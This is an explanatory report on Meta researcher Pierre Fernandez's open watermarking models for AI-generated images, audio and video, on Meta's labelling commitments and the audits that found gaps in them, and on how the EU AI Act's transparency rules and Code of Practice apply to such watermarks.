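# Pierre Fernandez's open watermarking models, Meta's labelling promises and provenance rules

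## Who is Pierre Fernandez, and how do his watermarks work?

Pierre Fernandez is a research scientist at Meta in Paris who builds invisible watermarks, which are signals hidden in a file's pixels, sound or text that software can read but people do not notice. He studied at École polytechnique and Paris-Saclay, then came to Meta in 2021 for a doctorate shared with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, which he defended in January 2025. By then he had joined the staff of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, where he helped build a watermarking team that grew from zero to eight people in a year. He lists the FAIR job as his current one on his CV, whose latest figures date from January 2026, and writes there that he has advised on the EU's code of practice for labelling AI-generated content.

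In his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), Fernandez dates digital watermarking to the early 1990s, when the owners of films and music wanted to stop unauthorised copying on the young internet. Research slowed in the 2010s and picked up again around 2020, when convincing image and text generators arrived. A company that runs a generator controls its output, so it can mark each file as machine-made before releasing it.

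### Four ways to recognise a generated file

Files usually change as they spread online. Platforms recompress them, and people post screenshots or crop them. The ways of recognising AI-generated content differ mostly in what survives these changes.

A forensic classifier looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as odd frequencies in an image. It doesn't rely on a label that a screenshot could remove, but the traces are faint, and ordinary processing blurs them. Fernandez cites a leading detector that does no better than guessing after JPEG compression alone, because all the real photographs in its training data were JPEGs. Even the best classifier that Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues knew of when they wrote *The Stable Signature* (2023) caught only half of the generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. At those rates, a platform that receives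 a billion real images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million of them and still miss half of the generated ones.

Provenance metadata is information about a file's origin (who made it, when, with what tool) stored alongside the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and its Content Credentials carry a digital signature. The maker signs with a private key, anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, and forging one without the private key is extremely hard. The signed record also contains a hash, a short number computed from the file's exact bytes, so tampering can be detected. A screenshot copies only the pixels, so it loses the record, and re-uploading often removes it too. Re-encoding changes the bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the record is still there. Fernandez cites a 2018 study by the company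 Imatag in which only 3% of images online had copyright metadata. He thinks signed metadata suits people who want their genuine work traced back to them, but is much less useful for tracing AI content circulating online.

A platform can also compute a compact description, or fingerprint, of each known file, store it in a database and compare new uploads against the database. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for finding images of child sexual abuse, works this way. Since the fingerprint comes from the content, taking a screenshot or uploading the file again cannot remove it. Edits change the fingerprint, though (Fernandez gives the example of a recording sped up by a quarter), and searches of a huge database have to be approximate, so the platform misses some copies. Fernandez thinks fingerprints can't be used for moderation tools that anyone can run, because someone has to hold the database.

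A watermark travels inside the content and needs no database of past files. Re-encoding weakens it, as do resizing and cropping, and a screenshot is roughly all of these at once. Whether enough of the signal survives depends on how well its designers prepared for the damage. (And a watermark is no help at all with a file whose maker never added one.)

### Training an embedder and a detector together

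Fernandez's models descend from HiDDeN, a 2018 system by Zhu and colleagues that trains two neural networks together. The embedder takes an image and a string of bits and produces a faint pattern, which the program adds to the image. The detector, which many papers call an extractor, takes the marked image and predicts the bits. During training, a step between the two networks damages the image at random, for example by cropping it, rotating it, changing its brightness or compressing it as a JPEG. Training adjusts both networks to reduce two errors, the bits that the detector gets wrong and the visible difference between the marked image and the original. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a stronger pattern is easier to detect but more visible.

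Training passes corrections backwards through every step, but the rounding in JPEG compression blocks them. Fernandez and his co-authors run the real compression on the way forward, then pass the corrections back as though the compression had changed nothing.

Random damage during training makes the watermark more robust, meaning better able to survive ordinary processing. Fernandez and colleagues trained small 16-bit detectors with and without it. Adding the damage raised the share of bits read correctly from 56% to 99% after a quarter turn, from 50% to 90% after heavy JPEG compression, and from 48% to 91% after resizing. Guessing would get 50%. Both versions read cropped images perfectly. Deliberate removal is harder to prevent, especially if the attacker has the detector.

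### Putting the mark inside the generator

The obvious way to use such a pair is post-hoc, running the embedder on an image after it has been generated. This gives little protection when the generator is published. The open-source release of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a post-hoc watermark that users could switch off by disabling a single line of code. Meta's blog post *Stable Signature* (6 October 2023) presented a remedy by Fernandez and four co-authors, an in-model watermark built into the generator's weights.

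Stable Signature applies to latent diffusion models, which compose an image in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues first train an embedder and a detector in the usual way, then discard the embedder. They choose a fixed 48-bit signature and retrain the decoder so that the detector can read the signature in its images, while keeping those images close to what the original decoder would have made. The retraining takes 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. Users have no separate marking step to delete, though someone with the weights can still try to retrain the decoder to remove the signature.

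Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on a 2.2-billion-parameter generator trained on licensed images. Using captions from the COCO image dataset as prompts, they made 1,000 images for each of ten signatures. When they cropped the images to 10% of their content, the detector still recognised over 90% of them, at a false positive rate (the share of unmarked images wrongly reported as marked) below one in a million. At a stricter rate of one in a billion, it recognised 99% of untouched images and 84% of the crops, but only 65% of images that had been through a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression together. The crops all came from the centre of the picture, which makes the result look a little better than it otherwise would. The mark sits mostly in textured areas, and the researchers concede that there is no way to decode a crop of blue sky.

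### How many matching bits are enough?

Those false positive rates come from a formula, because measuring a rate of one in a billion would take billions of images. The detector outputs 48 bits for any image, marked or not. The program counts how many match the signature and reports a watermark if the count reaches a threshold.

Suppose that an unmarked image yields 48 independent fair coin flips. There are 2^48 possible strings, about 281 trillion, all equally likely. Of these, C(48, i) agree with the signature in exactly i places, where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 48. The chance of at least 41 matches is therefore

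[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2^48 = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656,

which is about 3.1 in 10 million. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images would get about 310 false alarms. If it settled for 40 matches, the rate would rise to about 1.7 in a million. So 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million, and it is the one that Fernandez and colleagues used for that purpose. A marked image can lose seven of its 48 bits to cropping and compression and still pass.

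The same scheme can tell users apart if the provider gives each of them a copy of the generator with its own signature. Each extra signature adds another chance of a coincidental match, so with 1,000 users the threshold has to rise to 44. In a test extrapolated to 100,000 users, the detector identified the right user for 98% of unedited images and 40% of images after the combined edit.

All of this assumes that the bits behave like independent, fair coin flips, but a neural network's output depends on what is in the picture. One texture may push several bits the same way, and some bits may come out as 1 for almost every image. In the uncorrected Stable Signature detector, one bit did so for 95% of unmarked images. If the 48 bits moved in 24 locked pairs, with both bits in a pair either agreeing or disagreeing with the signature, reaching 41 matches would take 21 of the 24 pairs. That would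 happen by luck about 1.4 times in 10,000, over 400 times as often as the formula predicts.

Fernandez and colleagues reduced this problem by whitening, a correction at the end of the detector that centres the bits and removes most of the correlation between them. Even so, the most lopsided bit came out as 1 for 68% of unmarked images, against 52% in a simulation with fair coin flips. They then tested the detector on 1.4 million ordinary photographs with ten different signatures. The false alarm rate followed the formula closely, falling slightly below it at the rarest levels. This is decent evidence, but it is limited at high thresholds, because 14 million comparisons should produce only about four false alarms at a threshold of 41. The one-in-a-billion figures are extrapolated. Drawings, screenshots of text or flat graphics might also behave differently from photographs.

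### Marking part of a recording or a picture

Stable Signature produces one result for a whole image, but AI-generated material is often only part of a file. When a generator filled in one masked area of a photograph and left the rest unmarked, the share of bits that the detector read correctly fell from 99% to 89%, and to 76% after a crop. Two later models produce a result for each small piece of a file instead. Fernandez is joint first author of the papers on both.

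AudioSeal watermarks audio, chiefly cloned speech. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use recordings with 16,000 samples a second, and their detector estimates the probability that each sample is watermarked. To train it, they replaced short stretches of marked audio with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, and penalised the detector wherever it misjudged which stretches were still marked. They also penalised any part of the watermark that was loud compared with the speech at the same moment and in the same frequency band, because listeners don't notice a quieter sound there. The embedder can also add a 16-bit message identifying the model that made the clip, but detection works without it.

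When one second of a ten-second clip was marked, AudioSeal's detector located it almost exactly, scoring 0.99 for overlap, where 1 is perfect. WavMark, the strongest earlier system, scored 0.35. AudioSeal's detector also ran 485 times faster on unmarked audio, which matters a lot on a platform where most uploads carry no mark.

San Roman and colleagues then edited 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips. AudioSeal made almost no mistakes after MP3 compression, resampling or speeding up by a quarter. After a highpass filter, which removes low frequencies, the detector caught 82% of marked clips but also wrongly flagged 60% of unmarked ones. WavMark made no mistakes on that filter but was useless after a lowpass filter, which removes high frequencies. These figures are generous, because San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each edit, and a platform cannot know which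 edits a file has had. They also tested whether AudioSeal could identify which of 10,000 model versions had made a clip. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it detected the clip and named the right version 56% of the time.

Watermark Anything, from November 2024, detects watermarks in individual pixels, much as AudioSeal does in individual sound samples. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that produces 33 numbers for each pixel, one for whether the pixel is marked and 32 for the bits of a message. In training, the researchers paste marked and unmarked regions together along random outlines, then damage the image in the usual ways. In a second round of training, they put up to three messages in one image and move the pattern into busy areas, where the eye is less sensitive. To read an image, the program discards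 the pixels that look unmarked and groups the rest by the message they carry, so it can find several signatures in a collage of pictures from different generators.

On 10,000 COCO images with only a tenth of the area marked, the detector flagged every one and read 95% of the bits. It also flagged 0.04% of unmarked images, which would mean 400,000 false alarms per billion images, over a thousand times the rate in the 48-bit calculation. The detector reports a watermark if more than 7% of the pixels look marked, a threshold that Sander and colleagues set by experiment to compare fairly with older methods. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more of the small marked regions that the model is designed to find.

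Reading several messages from one image is less reliable. Sander and colleagues hid five in separate patches, each a tenth of the image, and read over 95% of the bits after mirroring the picture and changing its contrast. When they added JPEG compression to those two edits, the method failed. Platforms routinely compress uploads, so this ability is for now closer to a demonstration than a tool. Sander and colleagues also admit that the mark can be visible, for instance as a repeating pattern in animal fur. MaskMark, a competing method from *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), hides the same 32 bits with about the same loss of image quality. It read practically all of them after geometric edits, compared with 90% for Watermark Anything.

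### Following a mark through video

Marking each frame of a video as a separate image is slow. Compression also removes much of a faint signal, because codecs such as H.264 store many frames as small changes to their neighbours. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues addressed these problems in *Video Seal* (December 2024), whose watermark carries 96 bits. They trained it first on still images, which is quicker, and then on a mixture of images and short clips, with real H.264 compression among the random edits. Towards the end they froze the embedder and trained only the detector, which improved detection without making the mark more visible.

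To save time, the embedder makes a pattern for one frame in four, and the program copies it onto the next three. Longer gaps would save more time, but the pattern follows the shapes in its original frame, so in a fast scene it can trail behind them like a shadow. The detector reads each frame separately and averages the results.

Fernandez and colleagues compared Video Seal with five image watermarks that they had adapted to video, reading the first three seconds of each clip. After combined edits, such as H.264 compression followed by a crop and a change of brightness, Video Seal read 73% of its bits correctly. The best of the others managed 61%, and three were at or near the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 73% over 96 bits is hard to reach by luck. They put the typical odds at around one in 100 million, on the same coin-flip assumption as before. Video Seal's advantage was in surviving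 a crop or a tilt on top of the compression. Against compression alone, TrustMark, a 100-bit image watermark, read 87% of its bits and Video Seal 85%.

Successors include Pixel Seal (December 2025), which watermarks images and video. It keeps the mark invisible by using a rival network trained to spot it, rather than a direct measure of visual difference.

### Licences

Anyone can download these models, but the licence terms are less clear than Meta's publicity suggests. Meta says the whole family, which it calls Meta Seal, has open weights and an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Meta's release notes for AudioSeal date its move to full MIT terms, including the weights, to 2 April 2024. Fernandez and colleagues released Video Seal under what they called a permissive licence. For Watermark Anything, this report relies on Meta's description of the family. But in April 2025 Ecosyste.ms,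 an index of open-source software, listed Stable Signature's licence as "other", so a company that wants to build on that model should read the licence file before assuming MIT terms apply.

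## What did Meta promise about labelling AI content, and what has it deployed?

Meta made a promise about its own products on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (WilmerHale, 2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Publishing watermarking models does not commit Meta to using them in its products.

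The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers labelling. The companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for the audio and visual content that their public systems create. Because of the "and/or", metadata alone would be enough. The mark has to identify the service or model, but not the user. The companies also promise to develop "tools or APIs" (an API lets other software submit files automatically) that can determine whether their own system made a file. The text doesn't specify who should have access to these tools.

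The commitments cover only models that are more powerful overall than anything released by July 2023. For images, the comparison is with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator from 2022. Since there is no test for "more powerful", a company could argue that a modest new image generator was exempt. The labelling promise also applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark. It excludes text, content that people can easily tell from reality, and the default voices of AI assistants.

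Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, acknowledged that the agreements defined no recourse against a company that broke them, but said the government would use every lever it had, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

These commitments were separate from President Biden's executive order on AI, which came three months later, in October 2023. The order instructed federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fernandez (2026) merges the two in a conference talk, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*. His slide lists a White House executive order of "June 2023" under which companies committed to label AI content, and marks it "Canceled". The companies, however, said they intended their pledge to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came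 into force.

### Labels that rely on metadata

Meta announced its labelling policy in February 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, told Good Morning America that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would label AI-generated images in the coming months, including those from other companies' tools. In its announcement, as quoted by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta said it would label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock "as they implement their ...".

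The "invisible markers" that Meta's announcement described in other companies' images were provenance metadata, not watermarks. They were either C2PA Content Credentials or a simpler field in the IPTC's own standard that records how an image was made. A screenshot removes both. Meta's own image generator added an invisible watermark as well as metadata. Video was harder to label because most companies had not begun to put markers in it, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta calls on industry to label AI-generated content actively* noted. For realistic video and audio, Meta relied on users to disclose that they had used AI.

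The labels, now called "AI info", began to appear in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users saw the label on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). On both services, users clicked or otherwise acted on the label only about once for every 15,000 views. These totals don't measure what share of AI content Meta caught, because nobody knows how much went unlabelled.

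### Invisible watermarks in Meta's products

Fernandez's watermarks reached Meta's products during the same period. In his CV, he says he developed watermarking for Imagine (an image generator with 100,000 daily users), the speech translation system Seamless, and the audio generator Audiobox, which he connects with automatic dubbing on Instagram. His later work went into the video generator Movie Gen, Facebook videos and the Instagram feed. He doesn't say which published model, if any, each product uses, so it is unclear how closely the deployed versions resemble the open ones.

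Some of this work had little to do with labelling AI content. Fernandez reports savings of $1.4 million a year from using watermarks to detect copies automatically. In a November 2025 engineering post, Meta lists detecting AI-generated videos as one use of its video watermarks, along with others such as identifying who posted a video first or which camera recorded it.

The post also describes problems that research papers rarely mention. Graphics processors (GPUs) run neural networks quickly, but the ones available to Meta's service could not encode video, so each frame had to go back to an ordinary processor for compression. Loading the small watermarking model also took much of the total time. Meta's engineers tried running the whole job on ordinary processors. This took more than twice as long at first, but after tuning it came within 5% of the GPUs' speed, and one machine could process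 several videos at once without slowing down.

The first version also made compressed videos about 20% larger at the same quality, because codecs needed extra bits to encode the watermark. The engineers reduced this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. Standard quality scores were high even when the watermark was visible, so they had people inspect videos and adjusted the settings by eye. They say the finished system reads the marks accurately, but they don't publish a detection rate or say how many videos carry a watermark.

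### Why companies usually mark files after generation

In his 2026 talk, Fernandez says that companies almost always use post-hoc watermarks, except for text. Stable Signature, whose paper he led, instead builds the watermark into the generator, and he says that marking during generation protects better against deliberate removal. He explains the companies' choice more by how they work than by how well the watermarks resist removal.

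He illustrates it with Tree-Ring, a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, and Tree-Ring hides a pattern in that starting noise. To find the pattern, the detector has to run the process backwards, which takes about ten seconds per image. Fernandez considers this impossible at the scale of Facebook and Instagram, and very costly to offer to outsiders through an API. Checking a billion images a day (a round number for illustration) would keep about 116,000 processors busy around the clock.

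Releasing a new generator would double the computing. Running the process backwards requires the model that made the picture, so the platform would have to check each upload against both the old and the new generator. A post-hoc detector doesn't depend on the generator, so it keeps working when the company replaces the model. Even so, Fernandez would like researchers to find ways to improve an embedder without replacing its detector.

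Marking images during generation means retraining the generator or changing how it produces each picture, and Fernandez says the people who build generators do not like others touching that process. Meta also makes devices that take photographs, which would need post-hoc watermarks anyway because no generator produces them. Fernandez suggests a small embedder on the camera and a larger one on the servers, with a single detector that can read both marks, but presents this as an open research question.

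Tree-Ring is an extreme example. Stable Signature's detector is an ordinary neural network that processes an image in one pass, so the ten-second objection doesn't apply to it, but the objection about changing the generator does. Stable Signature's main advantage is also smaller for a company that keeps its generator on its own servers, because users can't switch off a separate watermarking step there.

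### What the labels missed

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content in an audit published in October 2025. It posted AI images and videos 516 times on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Meta and Google regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta did not dispute the findings.

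Indicator's March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used over 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or 14%. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. Instagram was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October.

Meta joined the steering committee of C2PA, the body behind the Content Credentials standard, in September 2024 (C2PA, 2024). Yet Indicator's auditor noticed that images and videos from Meta's own website, meta.ai, did not seem to carry Content Credentials. Meta was using the simpler IPTC field instead. The IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

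Indicator chose the files for its audits, and the results varied with the device used for uploading, so 14% is not an estimate for Instagram as a whole. The audits also left out Facebook. Still, they measure the share of known AI content that gets a label, which Meta's totals do not.

Also in March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the system after reviewing one Facebook video. The Board is a group of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, though its wider recommendations do not. According to the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a page posing as a news source posted fake footage of destruction in Haifa two days into the June 2025 war. The video received over 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no Meta reviewer or fact-checker looked at it.

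Meta told the Board that it could automatically label only still images, using their metadata. A video got a label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or Meta's in-house policy team decided to add one, and a page pretending to film a war was unlikely to disclose. The Board found these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" and ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, which only the policy team can apply. By the time the team examined the video, it thought too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

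This is hard to reconcile with the engineering post of four months earlier, in which Meta listed detecting AI-generated videos among the uses of its watermarks. The two accounts could both be accurate if the detector covered only some of Meta's own videos or was not used for the public labels. In either case, users still had no automatic label on video, even though Meta had a working detector.

The Board recommended that Meta add both invisible watermarks and Content Credentials to everything its AI tools produce, and show the provenance information to users. These measures would have identified the Haifa video only if one of Meta's tools had made it, and the Board thought the video had probably first appeared on TikTok. For content made with other tools, the Board wanted Meta to invest in better AI detection.

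### Content Seal and the Reuters test

Four months later Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, that puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal in every picture. AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector, dates the launch to 7 July 2026 and says a public web tool for checking images followed a day later. It quotes Meta's claim that the watermark stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Content Seal is proprietary and separate from the open Meta Seal models. Fernandez's CV predates Content Seal and does not mention it, and his work on earlier products does not show that he worked on this one.

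Reuters tested the claim within days, in a report carried by GDN Online. Its journalists generated 40 images with Muse Image, and Meta's tool recognised all of them. When they cropped the same images to between about a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 55%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark should survive common edits but might be lost "if an image is heavily cropped".

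At first sight this looks much worse than the research results. Stable Signature's detector recognised over 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content. But the two figures aren't directly comparable:

- The crops may have been different. If Reuters measured size by area, a third to a half of each picture remained. If it measured width and height, only a ninth to a quarter did. Fernandez and colleagues always cropped around the centre, while the Reuters report doesn't say which parts its journalists kept.
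- Meta's tool may use a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more crops even if the watermark were equally strong.
- Saving a cropped picture may also compress it again, which weakens the watermark further.
- Reuters used only 40 images, so the true miss rate for similar crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%.

So we can't tell from the test whether Content Seal is weaker than the open models, but the test does show that Meta's claim about cropping was too broad. Someone who cuts one person out of a group photograph may easily remove more than half the picture.

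The detector also covers only content from Meta's own tools. The EBU (2026), the association of public broadcasters, reports that by late summer the detector accepted images, audio, web links and videos of up to 50 MB. By then OpenAI had adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, while Meta kept its own. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin therefore has to try several detectors, and negative results from all of them don't prove that the picture is real.

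Other companies' detectors had trouble too. In August 2026, the publication Indicator reported in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that it and the human rights group WITNESS had looked at 13 companies, including Meta, and found dedicated detectors at six. Only one of the six detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator.

### Penalties for unlabelled posts

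At the end of August 2026, Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts were not clearly labelled (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). On 2 December, Meta extended penalties to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook.

The new rule covers realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Users already had to label video and audio (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). Meta stops recommending any such post it detects without a label. The creator can then add the label or ask for a review, but Meta restricts the whole profile or page after repeated failures (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). The rule exempts obviously unreal content and minimally edited images (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated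 Content*, 2026).

The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) that Instagram will also warn creators before they post if it finds a watermark or another sign of AI. Meta admits that its detection can miss AI content and can flag content that isn't AI. A photographer whose work is wrongly flagged now loses part of their audience until a review corrects the mistake, so the false positive rate matters more than it did when the only consequence was a label.

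The rule gives honest creators a good reason to disclose, but Meta can only penalise what it detects. It can more easily detect a picture posted straight from Muse Image than one cropped to a small part of the original, or one from a generator that adds no watermark.

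## What does EU law require, and can these watermarks satisfy it?

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Meta is a provider because it supplies Muse Image. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

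Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the parties that use an AI system under their own authority, such as an advertising agency that makes a video with somebody else's generator. A deployer must tell the audience when content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear this disclosure, whereas only software needs to read the provider's mark. Purely personal use is exempt, but the exemption is narrow. According to the law firm William Fry, it would not cover a deepfake of a local politician shared on social media to criticise the politician's decisions.

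A platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer, at least under the draft guidelines described in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). Had these rules applied to the fake Haifa video, the generator's provider would have had to mark it, and whoever used the generator would have had to disclose its use. Article 50 would not have required Facebook to do anything. It also does not require Instagram to label a larger share of AI images than it did in March, when it labelled 14% of test images. Legal pressure on these platforms has to come from other laws, mainly the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create.

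The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) points out that deployers got no extension. Muse Image launched on 7 July, so if Meta was offering it in the EU before August, its extension has just run out.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50 doesn't specify a marking technique. The European Commission had six independent experts lead the writing of a voluntary code, which was published on 10 June 2026 after two drafts. Companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof of it. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities will assess those methods individually, according to the Commission.

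*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the view that in most cases no single technique passes all four tests. Signatories must therefore put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. A company may switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works as well as the two together.

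The four tests are less strict than they sound. A method is effective if people can get a result and understand it, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for this. To show that a method is reliable, the provider measures error rates on unaltered files of varied size and subject. Stable Signature's large false-alarm test used only photographs, so a provider relying on that model would also need to test it on drawings and screenshots. Robustness covers many changes, including cropping, recompression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Providers also have to assess deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content.

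The rules set no minimum score for these marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test themselves, subject to review by the authorities, so two companies could both report that their marks survive cropping and mean very different things by it. Companies can also assess their marks together, so a weak watermark may pass if the metadata makes up for it.

Signatories also have to provide a free way to check whether their system made a file. They can publish a specification that others can implement, release software, or run an online service with an API. If the public may come across the content, the public must have access to the detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free and unlimited access. An online service has to delete each file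 after checking it. (The second draft would also have required detectors to run locally or on servers in the EU. Freshfields still lists this as a requirement, but it isn't in the final measure.)

A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that can still read its old marks. For practical reasons, Fernandez already wants a way to improve the embedder while keeping the same detector, and this requirement adds a legal reason.

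### Finding the right detector

Somebody with a picture of unknown origin doesn't know whose detector to try. For metadata this is largely solved, because there is a common standard. For watermarks, the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- a standard access method, so that one tool can send a query to the right company's detector and interpret the answer;
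- a "signpost" in the content, which anyone can read and which indicates the detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that others can join;
- some other arrangement that works about as well.

A signpost could be a small extra watermark. Openly published models like Fernandez's seem well suited to this, since everyone needs to be able to read it. The watermark would have to distinguish many companies without raising false alarms. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the Code. Suppose each had its own 48-bit signature and the bits read from an unmarked image behaved like fair coin flips. Each image would then have 103 chances of a coincidental match. Keeping the total false positive rate below one in a million would require 43 of the 48 bits to match, compared with 41 for a single company, so the watermark would be slightly less robust.

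However, the extra watermark must not damage the main one, and anyone who can read it may also learn to remove or forge it. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) made a public watermark compulsory for audio, images and video but conceded that it could offer no security guarantees. The final version makes it optional. Forgery would probably do limited harm as long as the public watermark only directs people to a more secure detector, because that detector would not find the main watermark.

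The Code lets signatories use other people's marking and detection tools, including open-source ones, so a small company doesn't have to invent its own watermark to comply. It remains responsible for the result, however. A company could mark its videos with Video Seal and point users to the published detector. It would need to put its own identifier in the 96-bit message, because the check has to show that the video came from its system. The embedder is also public, so anyone could add the same identifier to real footage, and the company would have to address that in its assessment of attacks.

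### Meta's signature and Fernandez's role

Meta signed the Code in July 2026. By 18 November the Code had 266 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission. Meta signed only the provider section, which covers marking and detection, and not the deployer section on visible labels. Article 50(4) still applies whenever Meta acts as a deployer.

Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, explained the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. He supports helping people identify AI-generated media, but warns against "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that would overwhelm them and complicate regulation for providers. The concern about overwhelming people is reasonable, but it has little to do with the section Meta signed, because viewers don't see signed metadata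 or an invisible watermark unless a platform chooses to turn them into a label. Meta decides how its own platforms do that.

Fernandez describes himself on his CV as a "Technical advisor" for the Code. He is not one of the six experts who led the drafting, and he doesn't say whom he advised or on which measures. The latest figures in the CV date from January 2026, after the Code's first draft but before its second.

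### Does Content Seal meet the rules?

Content Seal can supply only one of the two required layers, so compliance also depends on the metadata Meta attaches to the same pictures. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but the IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. In March 2026, images from meta.ai seemed to carry only the IPTC's simpler, unsigned field. If the same is true of Muse Image, Meta doesn't meet the metadata requirement, however good its watermark is. Reinisch mentions Meta's work with C2PA, but not whether Muse Image attaches Content Credentials. Anyone can check by opening a freshly downloaded picture in a free Content Credentials viewer.

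Meta does better on access, having opened a web tool to the public in July. But Reinisch calls it a "research demo", and Meta told Reuters that it was a preview. Both descriptions suggest something temporary, while Meta must keep the service available, or replace it, for as long as it relies on the Code. The tool's limit of 50 MB per video allows about 80 seconds at five megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-definition video. The Code accepts some practical limits on very large files but none on the number of checks by newsrooms and fact-checkers. A daily cap that was reasonable for the public would therefore break the rule if it also applied to them. They would also need an API or downloadable software to check files in bulk, since a web page is useful mainly for single items.

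California's AI Transparency Act has imposed a similar duty since 2 August 2026. Providers of image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large platforms there must also show users the provenance data they find in posts.

Meta's detector recognises only content from Meta's own tools, and Meta has about two months to fix this before the February interoperability deadline. It could, for example, let a shared tool send queries to its server, so it wouldn't have to replace Content Seal with Google's SynthID or publish its detector's weights. Reinisch promises to keep Meta's approach "interoperable" but doesn't name a method.

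The tool's poor results on cropped images in the Reuters test count against it, because the Code lists cropping as an ordinary change. But the Code sets no minimum score, so the results don't prove a breach. If Muse Image's metadata does lack a signature, that would be a clearer failure.

### Generators that anyone can download

Meta runs Muse Image on its own servers, so it can put every picture through Content Seal before a user receives it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight generator can leave out the marking if it is a separate program, as Stable Diffusion's users could. Signed metadata is also easier to forge when software signs files on a user's own computer, because the private key has to be there and the user could copy it and sign anything. The Code relaxes its rules on protecting keys for this situation.

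The law puts most of the burden on whoever turns the weights into a product. Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than AI models, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to open-source systems but treat open-source components, such as models, separately, according to the law firm Reed Smith. So a company that publishes only weights probably has no marking duty, while one that builds an image app from them does. The app company can usually add a post-hoc watermark on its own servers, as Meta does. A watermark built into the weights would save the company some work, but it matters more for images that people make on their own computers.

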